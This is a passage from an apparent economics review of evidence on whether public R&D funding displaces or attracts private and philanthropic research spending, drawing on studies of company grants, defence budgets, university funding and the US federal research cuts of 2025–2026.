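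Borgomeo, Koenig and Miotto (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Subsidies on High-Tech Start-Ups*, applied the same method to an Italian programme for new technology companies. The subsidy led to substantial investment in intangible assets, such as software and licences, and improved the companies' results in the medium and long term. It had no effect on patenting, so patents are an unreliable sign of whether a subsidy has paid for additional research.

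| Competition | Smaller recipients | Larger recipients |
|---|---|---|
| UK lottery, charities | 0 below £100,000 of income; between −0.64 and −0.11 from £100,000 to £1 million | too imprecise to say |
| Czech ALFA, companies | −1.3 if the estimate includes the subsidy | around 1, imprecise |
| Northern Italy, companies | about 0 | about 1 |
| US Department of Energy, small companies | below 0, size unknown | not covered |

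### Whether a shortage of cash explains the pattern

In both literatures, the studies that found no displacement, or found crowding in, did so among recipients that were small and probably short of money. The obvious explanation is that these recipients had good projects they couldn't pay for. In the model of a company short of cash, total research rises by exactly the amount of the grant, which would explain a displacement rate of 0 but not crowding in. The small Italian companies and the smallest British charities fit this prediction closely.

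A company with no spare cash can't add 1.3 crowns of its own to every crown of subsidy, so a rate of −1.3 needs a further explanation. Either the company was short of cash and found a lender or investor, or it had the money but thought the project not quite worthwhile until the subsidy cut its cost. Howell's results show how a grant might lead an investor to step in. She argues that companies used the early grants to build prototypes, which showed investors whether the technology worked. She thought it unlikely that the award itself impressed investors, which agrees with the failure of the European quality stamps. Both results count against the idea that companies gain mainly from a public agency's endorsement.

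Size is only a rough proxy for cash, but studies that look at finances more directly mostly support the explanation. Howell found larger effects among companies that had more difficulty raising money. Bajgar and Srholec concluded in 2025 that financing constraints played an important part in the difference between smaller and larger Czech companies. Fornaro also describes a 2023 study by Howell and Brown, which found that employees of companies with Department of Energy grants received larger pay rises, especially those who had been there longest. Howell and Brown suggest that these companies had been too short of cash to pay people what their work was worth.

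That finding also shows that some of a grant can go on pay for work already done. This may look like additional research spending on paper, even though no additional research is done.

Scott Wallsten (2000) studied young, technology-intensive companies that won Small Business Innovation Research awards and found that they cut their own research spending in the following years. The companies were publicly traded, so they could raise money by selling more shares. The cash explanation would predict displacement at such companies, even though they were young and small. Wallsten didn't compare winners with near-winners, though, so his result is less secure than Howell's.

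Large companies may also replace more of their own research spending with grant money for a reason unrelated to their access to cash. A company with fifty research projects can enter the one most likely to win, which is often one it would have carried out anyway, while a company with a single idea has no such choice. This would produce the same divide by size even if every company could borrow freely, and the competitions reviewed here can't fully separate the two explanations.

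Evidence from Spain suggests that the size of the subsidy also matters. Sancho-Bosch and Huergo (2025), in *When More Is Not Better*, studied manufacturing companies from 2008 to 2018 and found that companies' net research investment first rose and then fell as the subsidy covered more of their research. The peak came at a much lower share of public funding in larger companies, as one would expect if they need less help to go ahead, whether because they have more cash or because they have more projects to choose from. They had no scores, so they reweighted the companies to make them comparable, and hidden differences between companies could have affected the result.

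A shortage of cash explains crowding in less well for charities. If it were the cause, the poorest charities should show the most crowding in, but the lottery charities with incomes below £100,000 showed none. Small charities can also experience displacement, as the small Canadian charities that Andreoni and Payne studied did.

What the grant pays for may matter more than the charity's size. One lottery applicant wanted to set up a volunteer bureau, and another wanted to replace a Brownie and Guide headquarters. A charity that wins money for such a project still has to raise its usual budget, so it has little reason to cut its fundraising. The Canadian figures cover all government grants, many of which probably pay for salaries and rent and so let a charity fundraise less.

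## Government research budgets and companies' own research spending

Studies of grant competitions measure what a company does after it wins money, but a government research budget also affects companies that never applied for any. Those companies may use the published results, lose ground to a subsidised rival or pay more for scientists. To include these effects, economists compare government and company research spending across industries and countries. At that scale, it is harder to rule out other factors that influence both kinds of spending.

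### Why 35 years of estimates disagreed

David and colleagues surveyed 33 sets of results in 1999, and in 11 of them public research money displaced private money on balance. The share showing displacement depended on what the researchers compared.

| What the researchers compared | Data from | Results | Results showing displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, or parts of companies | United States | 12 | 7 |
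| Companies, or parts of companies | other countries | 7 | 2 |
| Industries or whole countries | United States | 9 | 2 |
| Industries or whole countries | other countries | 5 | 0 |

Nearly half of the company studies found displacement, compared with one in seven of the studies of industries and countries. One explanation is that knowledge spreads, so a public project helps an industry more than it helps the company that carries it out. David and colleagues also gave two less encouraging explanations. Some industries attract more public and private money because they have more to discover, as biotechnology did after gene splicing became possible. Public money also raises scientists' pay, so companies' research spending overstates how much research they do.

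Company studies had a similar problem with common causes. In 1984 Frank Lichtenberg found that American companies with more government research money also spent more of their own. But within each company, increases in government money went with decreases in the company's own spending. A company with strong laboratories tends to win contracts and to invest its own money, which would explain the first result. The second result isn't certain either, because errors in the data distort changes more than levels. In 1988 he used the value of government contracts available for the kinds of product a company makes as an instrument, and the estimate again turned from positive to negative.

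Much of the American money was for defence contracts, and a government that pays for research on an aircraft may later buy the aircraft. This gives companies that hope for the order a reason to do research at their own expense. Lichtenberg tested this in 1987 with 187 companies. Once he counted government purchases separately, research contracts had no detectable effect on private research. Some of the increase in private research that earlier researchers attributed to government research money may therefore have come from the prospect of sales, which a plain grant doesn't offer.

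The results also varied with the period over which researchers looked for a response. In a study of 18 American industries, Lawrence Goldberg found that federal money reduced private research in the same year but increased it in the next, for a small overall gain. In the pharmaceutical industry, Andrew Toole found that public basic research raised companies' spending only after six to eight years.

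Companies may also respond differently to increases and cuts in public funding. Edwin Mansfield and Lorne Switzer interviewed research executives at 25 companies about energy projects. An extra federal dollar led the companies to add 6 cents of their own over two years (a displacement rate of −0.06), while a one-dollar cut led them to cut 44 cents over three years (−0.44). An average therefore depends on how many years of rising and falling budgets are in the data. Other American estimates of the time ranged from 8 cents of private money lost per public dollar to 74 cents gained.

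Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between programmes. In David and Hall's model (*Heart of Darkness*, 2000), crowding in is more likely when the government employs a small share of all researchers, when the supply of scientists can grow easily, when the money comes as grants instead of contracts, and when companies have many more projects that are nearly as profitable as their current ones. A small grant programme in a field with plenty of scientists would therefore have a different displacement rate from a large defence programme that competes for a few specialists, and differing estimates for the two could both be correct.

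David and colleagues declined to pool the results for this reason, and thought a formal meta-analysis virtually impossible. Dimos and Pugh (2016) later attempted one in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, using 52 studies of companies published since 2000. They also corrected for publication bias, which arises because researchers and journals prefer statistically significant results. Small studies give imprecise estimates, which reach significance only if they happen to be large. If imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones, the published average is probably too high. After the correction, Dimos and Pugh could reject crowding out, but they found no evidence that subsidies led companies to add much money of their own. That suggests a crowding-out rate near 0 for subsidised companies, though the estimate does not cover effects on their competitors.

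### Defence budgets as an outside source of variation

Military budgets are a good candidate for an instrument because they depend more on wars, threats and politics than on any industry's commercial prospects. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) used changes in predicted defence research spending as an instrument for all government-funded research. Private research rose after government research rose, both in data on industries in OECD countries and in data on French companies. They estimated that, on average, 10% more government-funded research leads to 5% to 6% more privately funded research, an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6. They also found that private research rose in the same industry in other countries. If so, a displacement rate for one country leaves out some of the crowding in.

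The method would fail if a military build-up encouraged private research by another route, such as the prospect of weapons orders, which Lichtenberg identified. The estimate has also changed. The 2019 version put the gain at 4.3%, according to ITIF (2019), an American technology policy think tank.

### From percentages to dollars

An elasticity isn't a displacement rate, because 1% of private research and 1% of public research are different amounts of money. If companies spend P dollars on research and the government spends G, a 1% rise in public spending costs G/100. With an elasticity of e, companies add e × P/100. Dividing the second by the first gives

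private dollars gained per public dollar = e × P/G

and the displacement rate is the same number with a minus sign.

Business funds 75% of American R&D today, according to the news outlet Science|Business. If the government funded all the rest, the ratio of private to public research (P/G) would be 3. At an elasticity of 0.55, the middle of Moretti and colleagues' range, a 10% rise in public research would raise private research by 5.5%. With $100 billion of public research and $300 billion of private research, an extra $10 billion from the government would therefore add $16.5 billion of private research, a displacement rate of −1.65. During the space race of the 1960s, about two thirds of American R&D was public, so P/G was 0.5. At the same elasticity, each extra public dollar would have added only 28 cents of private research.

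| Private research per dollar of public research (P/G) | Where it might apply | Private dollars gained per public dollar | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | hypothetical industry that depends on the government | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | United States in the 1960s | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| 3 | United States now | 1.65 | −1.65 |
| 20 | hypothetical industry with little public research | 11 | −11 |

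The last row is hard to believe. It implies that companies spend $11 more of their own money for each extra public dollar, and a smaller public budget would make the figure even larger. The calculation assumes that the percentage response is the same whatever the ratio. But an elasticity is an average over the industries and countries in the data, and it may not hold where public money is a tiny part of the total. The conversion is most reliable when the ratio is close to the ratio in the places researchers studied.

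The two amounts must also cover the same kinds of research as the estimate. ITIF described the 4.3% as the response to a 10% rise in defence research alone, whereas Moretti and colleagues' abstract refers to government-funded research of all kinds. If P is $300 billion, G is $100 billion and half of G is for defence, dividing by defence research alone would give $3.30 per dollar instead of $1.65. ITIF also applied the percentage to the entire $70 billion that the United States spent on defence research in 2004. Estimates from moderate budget changes are a weak guide to how much companies would have spent with no defence research.

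### How long companies take to respond

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, measured the response in dollars and followed it for 15 years. They collected the amounts Congress approved for research at the US defence and energy departments, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation. They used approvals instead of spending because agencies may spend the money years later, and companies can react as soon as they know it is coming.

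Fieldhouse and Mertens then read budget documents, speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why each of 257 large changes happened. They set aside 46 changes that responded to the state of the economy, such as the increase for the NIH in the 2009 stimulus package. The others mostly had long-term aims, such as putting a man on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer. They used statistical controls to remove what earlier productivity, stock prices and research spending could have predicted, and followed what happened next in quarterly data from 1948 to 2021.

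The table shows the lags after a rise in non-defence funding that increases the government's R&D capital by 1% at its peak. R&D capital is the accumulated value of past research spending, less what has become out of date.

| Time after Congress approves the money | What happens |
|---|---|
| first year and a half | government research spending hardly changes |
| 3 to 8 years | the number of researchers rises by up to 0.5% |
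| about 6 years | government research spending peaks |
| 7 to 13 years | an index of valuable new patents rises by up to 2% |
| 8 to 15 years | business productivity rises by about 0.2% |

Private R&D capital also rose, by at most 20 cents for each dollar of federal non-defence R&D capital (a displacement rate of −0.20), which Fieldhouse and Mertens call relatively small. Comparing this with Moretti and colleagues' estimates requires converting it back into an elasticity. After the Second World War, business R&D capital averaged 6.3% of American GDP and non-defence government R&D capital 3.9%, a ratio of 1.6, so 20 cents on the dollar corresponds to an elasticity of roughly 0.12. Moretti and colleagues' range is four to five times as high.

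The 20 cents reflects the mix of programmes whose funding changed. Most of the additional non-defence money went to NASA, and a rise in funding for another kind of research might attract more private money or less.

Government money may also have displaced other government money. Following a rise in non-defence funding, federal defence R&D capital fell by up to 34 cents on the dollar after 15 years, more than companies had added at their peak. But Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence of this fall when they broke down all public capital instead of all R&D capital.

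The response to defence research was larger but didn't last. Private R&D capital was up by 85 cents per dollar about five years after the approval, but later fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. The measured effect would therefore be strong crowding in at five years but nearly complete crowding out later. In Huang and colleagues' model of the economy, the order is reversed, with displacement first and benefits later.

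When defence research rose, non-defence government R&D capital also rose, by up to 93 cents per defence dollar. If the two peaked at about the same time, companies added 85 cents in response to nearly two public dollars, and the crowding-out rate would be about −0.44. The 85 cents therefore probably overstates the effect of defence research alone.

Kraemer, Tomasone and Calò found that the response in Europe was also slow but lasted longer. They used data from between 1981 and 2022 for 12 European Union countries, and for a wider group of 17 countries that included neither the United States nor the United Kingdom. They estimated the effects of a one-off rise in public defence research of 1% of GDP. Private research spending didn't change significantly in the first years, then grew and peaked around the ninth year. In the European Union, the total gain approached 2% of GDP, or nearly two private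 dollars per public dollar, which is a displacement rate close to −2.

This estimate is less secure than the American ones. Kraemer and colleagues assumed that defence research budgets don't respond to the economy, and acknowledged that this assumption may need more work. A rise of 1% of GDP is far above what these countries spend on defence research, so the estimate extrapolates from much smaller changes. And if countries that raise their defence research spending tend to keep it high, part of the later private spending is a response to later public money.

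They also found stronger and longer-lasting crowding in among the more innovative countries. But they sorted countries by a 2024 innovation ranking, and a country whose companies had responded strongly to public research over the previous 40 years would probably rank higher in 2024 as a result. The comparison therefore can't show that innovativeness causes the stronger response.

### Patents, machinery and economic output

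Some of the best-known evidence measures something other than research spending, so it can strengthen or weaken the case for crowding in but can't show how much company research spending each government dollar displaces.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied grants from the NIH. Its review panels are organised by field of science, but the institutes that pay for the research mostly cover a disease or part of the body. An area of research can therefore receive extra money because of how the scoring rules and budgets combine, not because it is more promising. Azoulay and colleagues used these chance differences in funding to estimate its effect. They traced grants to the resulting papers, and those papers to the company patents that cited them, so they could count patents that appeared many years later or concerned a different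 disease.

Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million from the NIH led to a net gain of 2.3 company patents. An earlier version of their study, described in NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting*, put the gain at 3.1 in the funded area alone. Companies might have produced some of that gain by moving researchers from other areas, but they checked for this and found little evidence that the grants crowded out private investment. Patenting also rose for inventions with no direct link to the grants, which suggests that the knowledge spread.

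These results make complete crowding out unlikely, since companies that had cut their own research spending by a dollar for every public dollar would probably not have patented more. But a company that gets better ideas from public research can produce more patents with the same or a smaller budget, so the displacement rate in medical research could be positive or negative.

*To what extent does public R&D leverage private capital investment?* (2025), an independent report published by the UK government, used nearly three decades of data from 35 OECD countries. Its measure of private capital investment combines companies' spending on machinery, buildings, software and research. For the UK, a 1% increase in public research spending was associated with a 0.15% to 0.20% increase in private capital investment in the same year, and a 0.58% to 0.68% increase in total over the following years.

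The later gains come mostly from the way the model carries investment over from one year to the next. The report put the share that carries over at 65% to 77%. At 70%, a first-year gain of 0.19% adds up to 0.19/(1 − 0.7), or 0.63%, even if companies don't respond any further to the research. The data allowed lags of at most three years in public research, which the report says is probably too short to capture new technology.

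Even the first-year effect is surprisingly large in dollars. If a country's companies invest 15 times as much in capital as the government spends on research, an elasticity of 0.19 means that each public dollar brings in $2.85 of private investment within a year. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that American government research spending had hardly changed by then. A common cause, such as an economic upswing, more likely explains much of the gain. The report adjusted for economic growth, employment and interest rates, but it also found that research paid for and carried out by foreign governments had about as large an effect on British investment as British public research did. It called this surprising and listed global investment trends among the possible reasons. Such trends could also explain the domestic result.

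The most recent claim of crowding in comes from research led by Vincenzo De Lipsis and published in *The Economic Journal*, which used more than 280 quarters of American data from 1947 to 2017. According to the University of Southampton's *Public research and development money unlocks lasting economic growth* (2026), each extra dollar of public research raised economic output by $2.60 to $4.30 after one year, partly because it stimulated private investment. These figures measure total economic output, so they don't show how much companies' own research spending rose or fell.

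Fieldhouse and Mertens, who covered nearly the same period, found no significant change in output in the short run after a rise in non-defence research funding. The timing of the data may explain part of the difference. According to the Southampton announcement, businesses may adjust their plans before the government has spent the money. Some of the private response then comes before the public spending that caused it, and a method that dates funding changes by when the money is spent can misjudge the size and timing of that response. Fieldhouse and Mertens avoided this problem by dating changes from approvals, which makes their finding of a slow response more convincing.

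### Research money that goes into pay

Nearly all these estimates measure spending in dollars, which overstates the extra research if scientists' pay rises. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that American government research spending significantly raised scientists' and engineers' pay. It concluded that a large part of the money went to higher pay for people who would have been doing research anyway, and that conventional estimates of the effect of research policy may be 30% to 50% too high.

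When a bigger government budget raises scientists' pay, companies have to match it, which can hide displacement. Suppose a government raises its research budget from $100 billion to $120 billion, and companies' research spending then rises from $200 billion to $206 billion. This looks like crowding in, with a crowding-out rate of −0.30. But if the bigger budget has also raised scientists' pay by 5%, and pay makes up 70% of the cost of research, research now costs 3.5% more.

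| | Spending before | Spending after | Spending after, at the old prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | $100 billion | $120 billion | $115.9 billion |
| Companies | $200 billion | $206 billion | $199.0 billion |
| Total | $300 billion | $326 billion | $315.0 billion |

Companies spend $6 billion more than before but do $1 billion less research. Each public dollar seems to have added $1.30 to total research if we count spending, but it added only 75 cents' worth of actual research.

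This bias affects studies of countries and industries more than comparisons between companies. If a grant winner and a near-winner both pay the higher wages, the increase cancels out when a researcher subtracts one company's spending from the other's. David and colleagues thought this might help explain why studies of national totals found crowding in more often than studies of company data. But company comparisons leave out the research that all companies give up when scientists become more expensive.

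Higher pay for researchers can't account for all the crowding in that later studies have found. Moretti and colleagues found that the additional private research raised productivity, which higher pay for the same work wouldn't do. Fieldhouse and Mertens adjusted their figures for prices, though this removes the bias only to the extent that the price index tracks the cost of research. They also found that the number of researchers rose within a few years of an increase in non-defence funding, and that after about ten years the number of people earning doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics was more than 1% higher.

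Public research money trains some of those people, since universities use grants to support doctoral students. A rise in public research spending is therefore most likely to go into higher pay in its first years, and the effect should weaken as new researchers qualify. If a government raises its budget quickly and cuts it again after five years, the higher pay may end before most of the new scientists finish their doctorates.

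## University research when federal money rises or is cut

According to *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016), the federal government paid for 63% of science research at American universities between 2010 and 2014. Universities paid for 19% themselves, and companies, non-profits, and state and local governments each paid for 5% to 6%. If federal money fell by a tenth, these three smaller groups of funders would have to raise their combined spending by more than a third to make up the difference.

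### What other funders do when federal money rises

Federal grants could make donors think that a university needs their gifts less, or that its research is good, since other scientists review the proposals. In estimates from 2001, an extra dollar of federal research money raised private donations to research universities by an average of 65 cents, a displacement rate of −0.65. It lowered donations by 9 cents at universities whose highest degree is a master's and by 45 cents at liberal arts colleges. The direction of these effects was the same with and without instruments for federal funding. One guess is that people who give to liberal arts colleges care mainly about teaching, so they learn little from a research grant except that the college has more money.

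Gannaway, Heutel and Price (2023), in *Research Grants Crowding out and Crowding in Donations to Higher Education*, studied individual donors using every private gift to one large public university from 1938 to 2012. Grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) increased the number of gifts but reduced their average size, so total donations could rise or fall. If a university receives 1,000 gifts of $100, 5% more gifts that are 5% smaller leave the total almost unchanged. The average can also fall without any existing donor giving less, if the grant attracts new donors who give small amounts.

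The NIH budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, giving economists an unusually large rise to study. *University R&D Funding Strategies in a Changing Federal Funding Environment* (Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood, 2014) used an instrumental variable to estimate that each federal dollar brought universities another 26 cents of research money from other sources. The effect was stronger at universities that had historically done less research. An earlier version of the paper put the gain at 33 cents and suggested that other funders may treat a successful federal application as a sign of quality. That would explain why less research-intensive universities gained more, as young charities did in Heutel's study of American non-profits.

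Lanahan and colleagues estimated the response of each type of other funder separately. They used an annual NSF survey in which universities divide their research spending by field and by source, and followed 3,460 fields, each roughly equivalent to a department, at 266 universities. A 1% rise in federal money was associated with 0.47% more from companies, 0.41% more from non-profits and 0.22% more from state and local governments. These percentages apply to small amounts, so the increases in dollars are smaller than they might suggest. The table converts some of the results into dollars, counting only the funders whose response held up in several versions of the analysis.

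| Average department | 1% more federal money | Extra money from others | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences, public universities | $224,000 | $21,700 from companies and non-profits | −0.10 |
| Life sciences, private universities | $433,000 | $35,000 from non-profits | −0.08 |
| Engineering, most research-active | $150,000 | $9,500 from state and local governments | −0.06 |
| Engineering, less research-active | $18,000 | $1,400 from companies | −0.08 |

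In percentage terms, company and non-profit funding responded most in the most research-active departments of mathematics and computer science, where 1% more federal money was associated with 1.2% more from companies and 1.1% more from non-profits. Lanahan and colleagues found no reliable effect when they looked at all departments in those subjects together.

Lanahan and colleagues don't claim to have measured cause and effect. Their method removes lasting differences between departments and uses earlier funding levels as instruments, but a department that hires a star scientist may still win more federal and company money in the same year. The instruments also failed a Sargan test, which checks whether they are consistent with one another, although the researchers note that the test is weak with this many instruments.

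Another problem is that 30% to 40% of the observations for each outside source were zero. Lanahan and colleagues replaced each zero with one dollar so they could take logarithms. On that scale, a rise from nothing to $50,000 counts about 16 times as much as a rise from $50,000 to $100,000. The results may depend heavily on which departments won or lost their only outside grant.

### What states do with their own research money

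States spent almost $2.5 billion on research in the 2021 fiscal year, compared with $190 billion of federal spending, so their reactions have less effect on total research funding. But they are a good test of whether one government cuts its budget when another pays. Wu estimated in 2009 that each dollar from an NSF programme for making research more competitive reduced states' own support for academic research by 50 cents. In 2017, Wu and Merriman found that a dollar of federal research money lowered state funding for public universities by 15 cents, and that the reduction was largest when federal funding was growing slowly.

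Figures for 2006 to 2021 show no such displacement. Federal research grants to universities had no detectable effect on state spending on university research. For state agencies, such as transport and environment departments, 1% more federal money led to 0.35% more state money, or 0.39% when estimated with instrumental variables, though the second estimate is significant only at the 10% level. A plausible reason for the difference is that legislators want research that benefits their own voters, which a study of the state's highways does more reliably than cancer research, which benefits everyone.

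Matching requirements in federal programmes may also explain some of the agencies' extra spending. A programme for transport planning typically pays 80% of the cost and the state pays 20%, or 25 cents per federal dollar. A programme for coastal reserves pays at most 70%, so the state adds at least 43 cents per federal dollar. States that accept such grants have to spend more, whatever their legislators think of the research.

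The result for universities may hide some displacement. About 17% of the university research spending that states recorded as their own in 2021 was federal money they had passed on. If a state passes on an extra $2 million of federal money and cuts its own funding by $2 million, its recorded spending doesn't change.

### When a field loses its federal money

The effects of cuts are hard to measure because Congress may cut a field that scientists are already leaving. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by looking at sudden, temporary cuts to narrow federal programmes. It counts a cut only if a programme lost at least 40% of its funding in a year, later recovered, and had fairly steady funding for the two years before. Sixty-one programmes met these conditions. Interviews and case studies suggest that the cuts typically happened because the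 government chose to spend more on some other programme that year.

Babina and colleagues had records of every research grant at 22 universities from 2001 to 2017, including everyone each grant paid, and linked them to patents, publications and tax records. They compared about 1,300 people who had received more than half their funding from a programme whose budget was about to be cut with 16,700 people who depended on programmes without such a cut. Before the cuts, the two groups' federal funding had followed similar trends.

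The programmes recovered within three years, but the researchers' federal funding fell by an average of 28% and stayed low. Researchers whose awards were at least two years old, and who were therefore more likely to need a new one, lost about 39%, compared with about 20% for those with more recent awards.

Private money replaced part of the loss, rising by 15% on average (statistically indistinguishable from no change) and by 29% in fields where private funding is common (barely significant at the 10% level). Researchers' total funding still fell by 14%.

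Babina and colleagues don't give a replacement rate in dollars, but their figures allow a rough one. Suppose a researcher has $100, of which $80 is federal, $13 private and $7 from elsewhere, which is close to the average. A 28% cut removes $22 of federal money, and a 15% rise in private money adds $2, so private funders replace 9 cents of each lost dollar. A separate estimate, with different controls, implies that total funding falls by only $14. In that case other funders must have added $8, or 36 cents per lost dollar. This second estimate is imprecise enough to allow a fall of $20, which would match the first result. The replacement rate is therefore somewhere around 10 to 40 cents per lost dollar.

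The 2020 working-paper version, *The Color of Money*, states in its abstract that an increase in the private share of funding offsets a decline in the federal share. But when the federal share falls, the other shares combined must rise, even if no private funder gives more. If a researcher with $80 of federal money and $20 of private money loses $30 of the federal money, the private share rises from 20% to 29% although private funding hasn't changed. The published version better describes private money as something that "partially compensates" for the loss.

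After a general cut, researchers may replace even less of the lost money. The researchers in these programmes were a small minority looking for private money while most of their colleagues still had federal grants. If every field lost 40% at once, far more people would apply to the same companies and foundations, and each would probably get less.

### Why a private dollar bought different research

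In the years after a cut, affected researchers were about 80% less likely to found or join a new high-technology company, and they published about 15% fewer papers. The lost papers were mostly in basic research and in the more important journals. Their chance of being an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, but the additional patents tended to attract few citations, and companies were more likely to own them.

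Babina and colleagues considered three explanations for the increase in patents and the declines in basic papers and new technology companies. The one that fits all three results is that private funders want to own the research they pay for. A researcher whose results belong to a sponsor can't easily use them to start a company, and may need the sponsor's permission to publish them. If researchers simply had less money, they should have produced fewer patents too. If private funders prefer applied research, that would explain the changes in patents and papers, but new technology companies also depend on applied ideas, so they should have become more common.

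The contracts support this explanation. Under one between a company and NYU Langone Health, a university medical centre in New York, the company owned all the results and gave the university a licence to use them for its own research and teaching. The University of Maryland's standard contract allows a sponsor to negotiate for exclusive commercial rights. Federal grants usually come with no such contract. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed the search method behind Google on a federal grant at Stanford University, and could build a company on it partly because the government claimed no rights to it. Babina and colleagues also found that over 40% of the patents that went to private companies went to a company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

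Private sponsors also seem to pay for access to researchers they might hire. NBER's *Are Federal and Private Research Funding Substitutes?*, a summary of the working paper, reports that of the privately funded researchers who later worked for any of the sponsoring companies, one fifth joined the one that had funded them. Federal money was more likely than private money to keep researchers in universities.

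These effects are large, but they concern rare events, so a few unusual careers could change the estimates considerably. In a normal year, only about 0.23% of the researchers held a new patent, or about three in a group of 1,300, and high-technology start-ups were similarly rare. The fall in publications is no longer statistically significant when Babina and colleagues allow for researchers in the same department or programme having similar experiences, but the fall in basic and high-impact papers still is.

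The private category combines companies with non-profits, so the data can't show what happens when a foundation replaces the federal government. A foundation that claims no patents and lets researchers publish freely would avoid the ownership problem, but it could still change the research by choosing different subjects or giving smaller, shorter grants. The median award in this data was $50,000 from private funders and $123,400 from the federal government.

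### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration began to disrupt federal research grants in 2025 and proposed much larger cuts for the 2026 budget. The proposal would have removed $30.5 billion from the NIH, the NSF, NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, according to France Córdova in Stanford Social Innovation Review. Córdova is a former NSF director who now runs the Science Philanthropy Alliance, which advises donors to science. She compared the cut with the $16.7 billion that philanthropy provided for science in 2022. Donors would have had to give almost three times as much as they did in 2022 to replace the whole cut. A 20% increase in all science philanthropy would have replaced about 11 cents of each lost dollar.

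According to Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026), Congress passed a nearly flat budget in January 2026. It rejected most of the administration's proposal, which would have cut basic and applied research by 37%.

A flat total doesn't protect the people whose grants were cancelled or delayed. Colleges4us' *How Federal Research Priorities Shape University Science and Hiring* reports that the NIH terminated or froze 5,843 grants and that the NSF cut 1,996, but it is a weak source and its count is unverified. It values the disrupted grants at $29.86 billion, a figure that includes Environmental Protection Agency grants, many of which don't pay for research.

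The pressure continued after Congress passed the budget. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported that some laboratories were shrinking their teams. The White House was also proposing a rule that would give political appointees more power over grants and favour priorities such as artificial intelligence and quantum computing. A July 2026 directive gives individual scientists priority over universities for $200 billion a year of federal research money, though it isn't clear how this would work.

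Foundations and other non-profits supplied about 15%, or roughly $17 billion, of the nearly $115 billion that American universities and non-profit research institutes spent on basic and applied research in 2023. The share rises to about 21% with income from past gifts, such as university endowments. Philanthropy has probably mattered more at the richest universities. In Murray's older study, *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, philanthropy provided almost 30% of the annual research funds of scientists at leading universities.

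Several foundations responded to the cuts with new programmes.

| Funder | Response | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Simons Foundation | salaries for 55 new junior faculty in New York State for three years | $45 million |
| Simons Foundation | more awards for collaborations and for reaching researchers at less-supported institutions | $33.7 million |
| Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation | support for about 400 postdoctoral researchers | $55 million |
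| Research Corporation for Science Advancement | help for 11 scientists who had lost or were waiting for funding | $0.8 million |
| Kavli Foundation | up to 20 fellowships for scientists with disrupted research, up from 5 | not stated |

The amounts in the table add up to $134.5 million, less than half a cent for each dollar of the proposed $30.5 billion cut. This isn't a replacement rate, because the list is incomplete and Congress didn't make the whole cut. Some of the money may also not be new to science. The Moore Foundation's $55 million came out of the more than $210 million it spent on science in 2025. If it would have spent the $210 million anyway, the $55 million went to the postdoctoral researchers instead of other scientists and added nothing to total science funding. The Simons Foundation, by contrast, said it would allocate more than usual.

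A 2025 survey by the Science Philanthropy Alliance has the same limitation. Nearly 80% of respondents were changing their grant-making, or considering it, because of shifts in federal funding. A foundation that extends current fellowships and makes fewer new awards would count among them, even if its total spending stayed the same.

Most foundation leaders who have spoken publicly don't think foundations should try to replace federal money. Harvey Fineberg, a retired president of the Moore Foundation, said that philanthropies can "fill gaps, not gulfs". Cynthia Friend, who runs the Kavli Foundation, thinks they do most good by paying for risky ideas until they are ready for federal funding. Córdova wants foundations to concentrate on young scientists and on preserving data, and some have. Four foundations set up a joint bridge funding programme for researchers affected by the federal disruption,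 and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation is paying organisations to archive public health and environmental data.

Philanthropists who fund research the government won't yet support depend on the government taking over later. Mark Raizen, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin whose work relies mostly on philanthropy, pointed out that federal agencies renew funding for good work, while foundations tend to stop once an idea has been shown to work. If federal money is no longer available at that point, a successful project may have no funder for its next stage.

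### Whether cuts mirror rises

Because other funding rose when federal funding rose, Lanahan and colleagues expected it to fall after a federal cut. Babina and colleagues found instead that private money rose slightly after a cut. Suppose a university loses $10 million of federal money. A displacement rate of −0.1, as in Lanahan's life-science departments, means that other funders withdraw another $1 million, for a total loss of $11 million. A rate between 0.1 and 0.4 means that they add $1 million to $4 million, which still leaves the university with a loss of $6 million to $9 million, most of the original cut.

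The two results could both be right, because they describe different recipients of federal money. A researcher with a secure federal grant has little reason to negotiate with a company, much as a charity may stop raising money after it wins a grant. A researcher who has just lost a grant has much more reason to do so. A department, however, can use federal money to hire staff and buy equipment that make it more attractive to companies and foundations, so its other income may rise and fall with its federal income.

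Babina and colleagues also studied 27 large, temporary rises in federal funding. Publications rose and patents fell, the reverse of what happened after cuts. The effects were about as large as those of cuts but less precisely measured, and the researchers describe them as at least weakly symmetrical. However, high-technology start-ups became less common after both rises and cuts, which doesn't fit that description. The comparison covers federal money and research output, so it doesn't establish how private funders react to a rise.

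Private funders probably don't respond to federal cuts and increases in equal and opposite ways. If a federal award attracts other money because it shows that a scientist is good, cancelling a whole programme shouldn't reverse the effect, because the cancellation isn't evidence about any individual scientist in it. Losing a single grant after a critical review might reverse it. A well-publicised cut can also attract more private money than an unpublicised increase of the same size would displace. The foundations that responded in 2025 knew about the federal disruption and received more applications because of it, whereas few donors notice when a programme grows.

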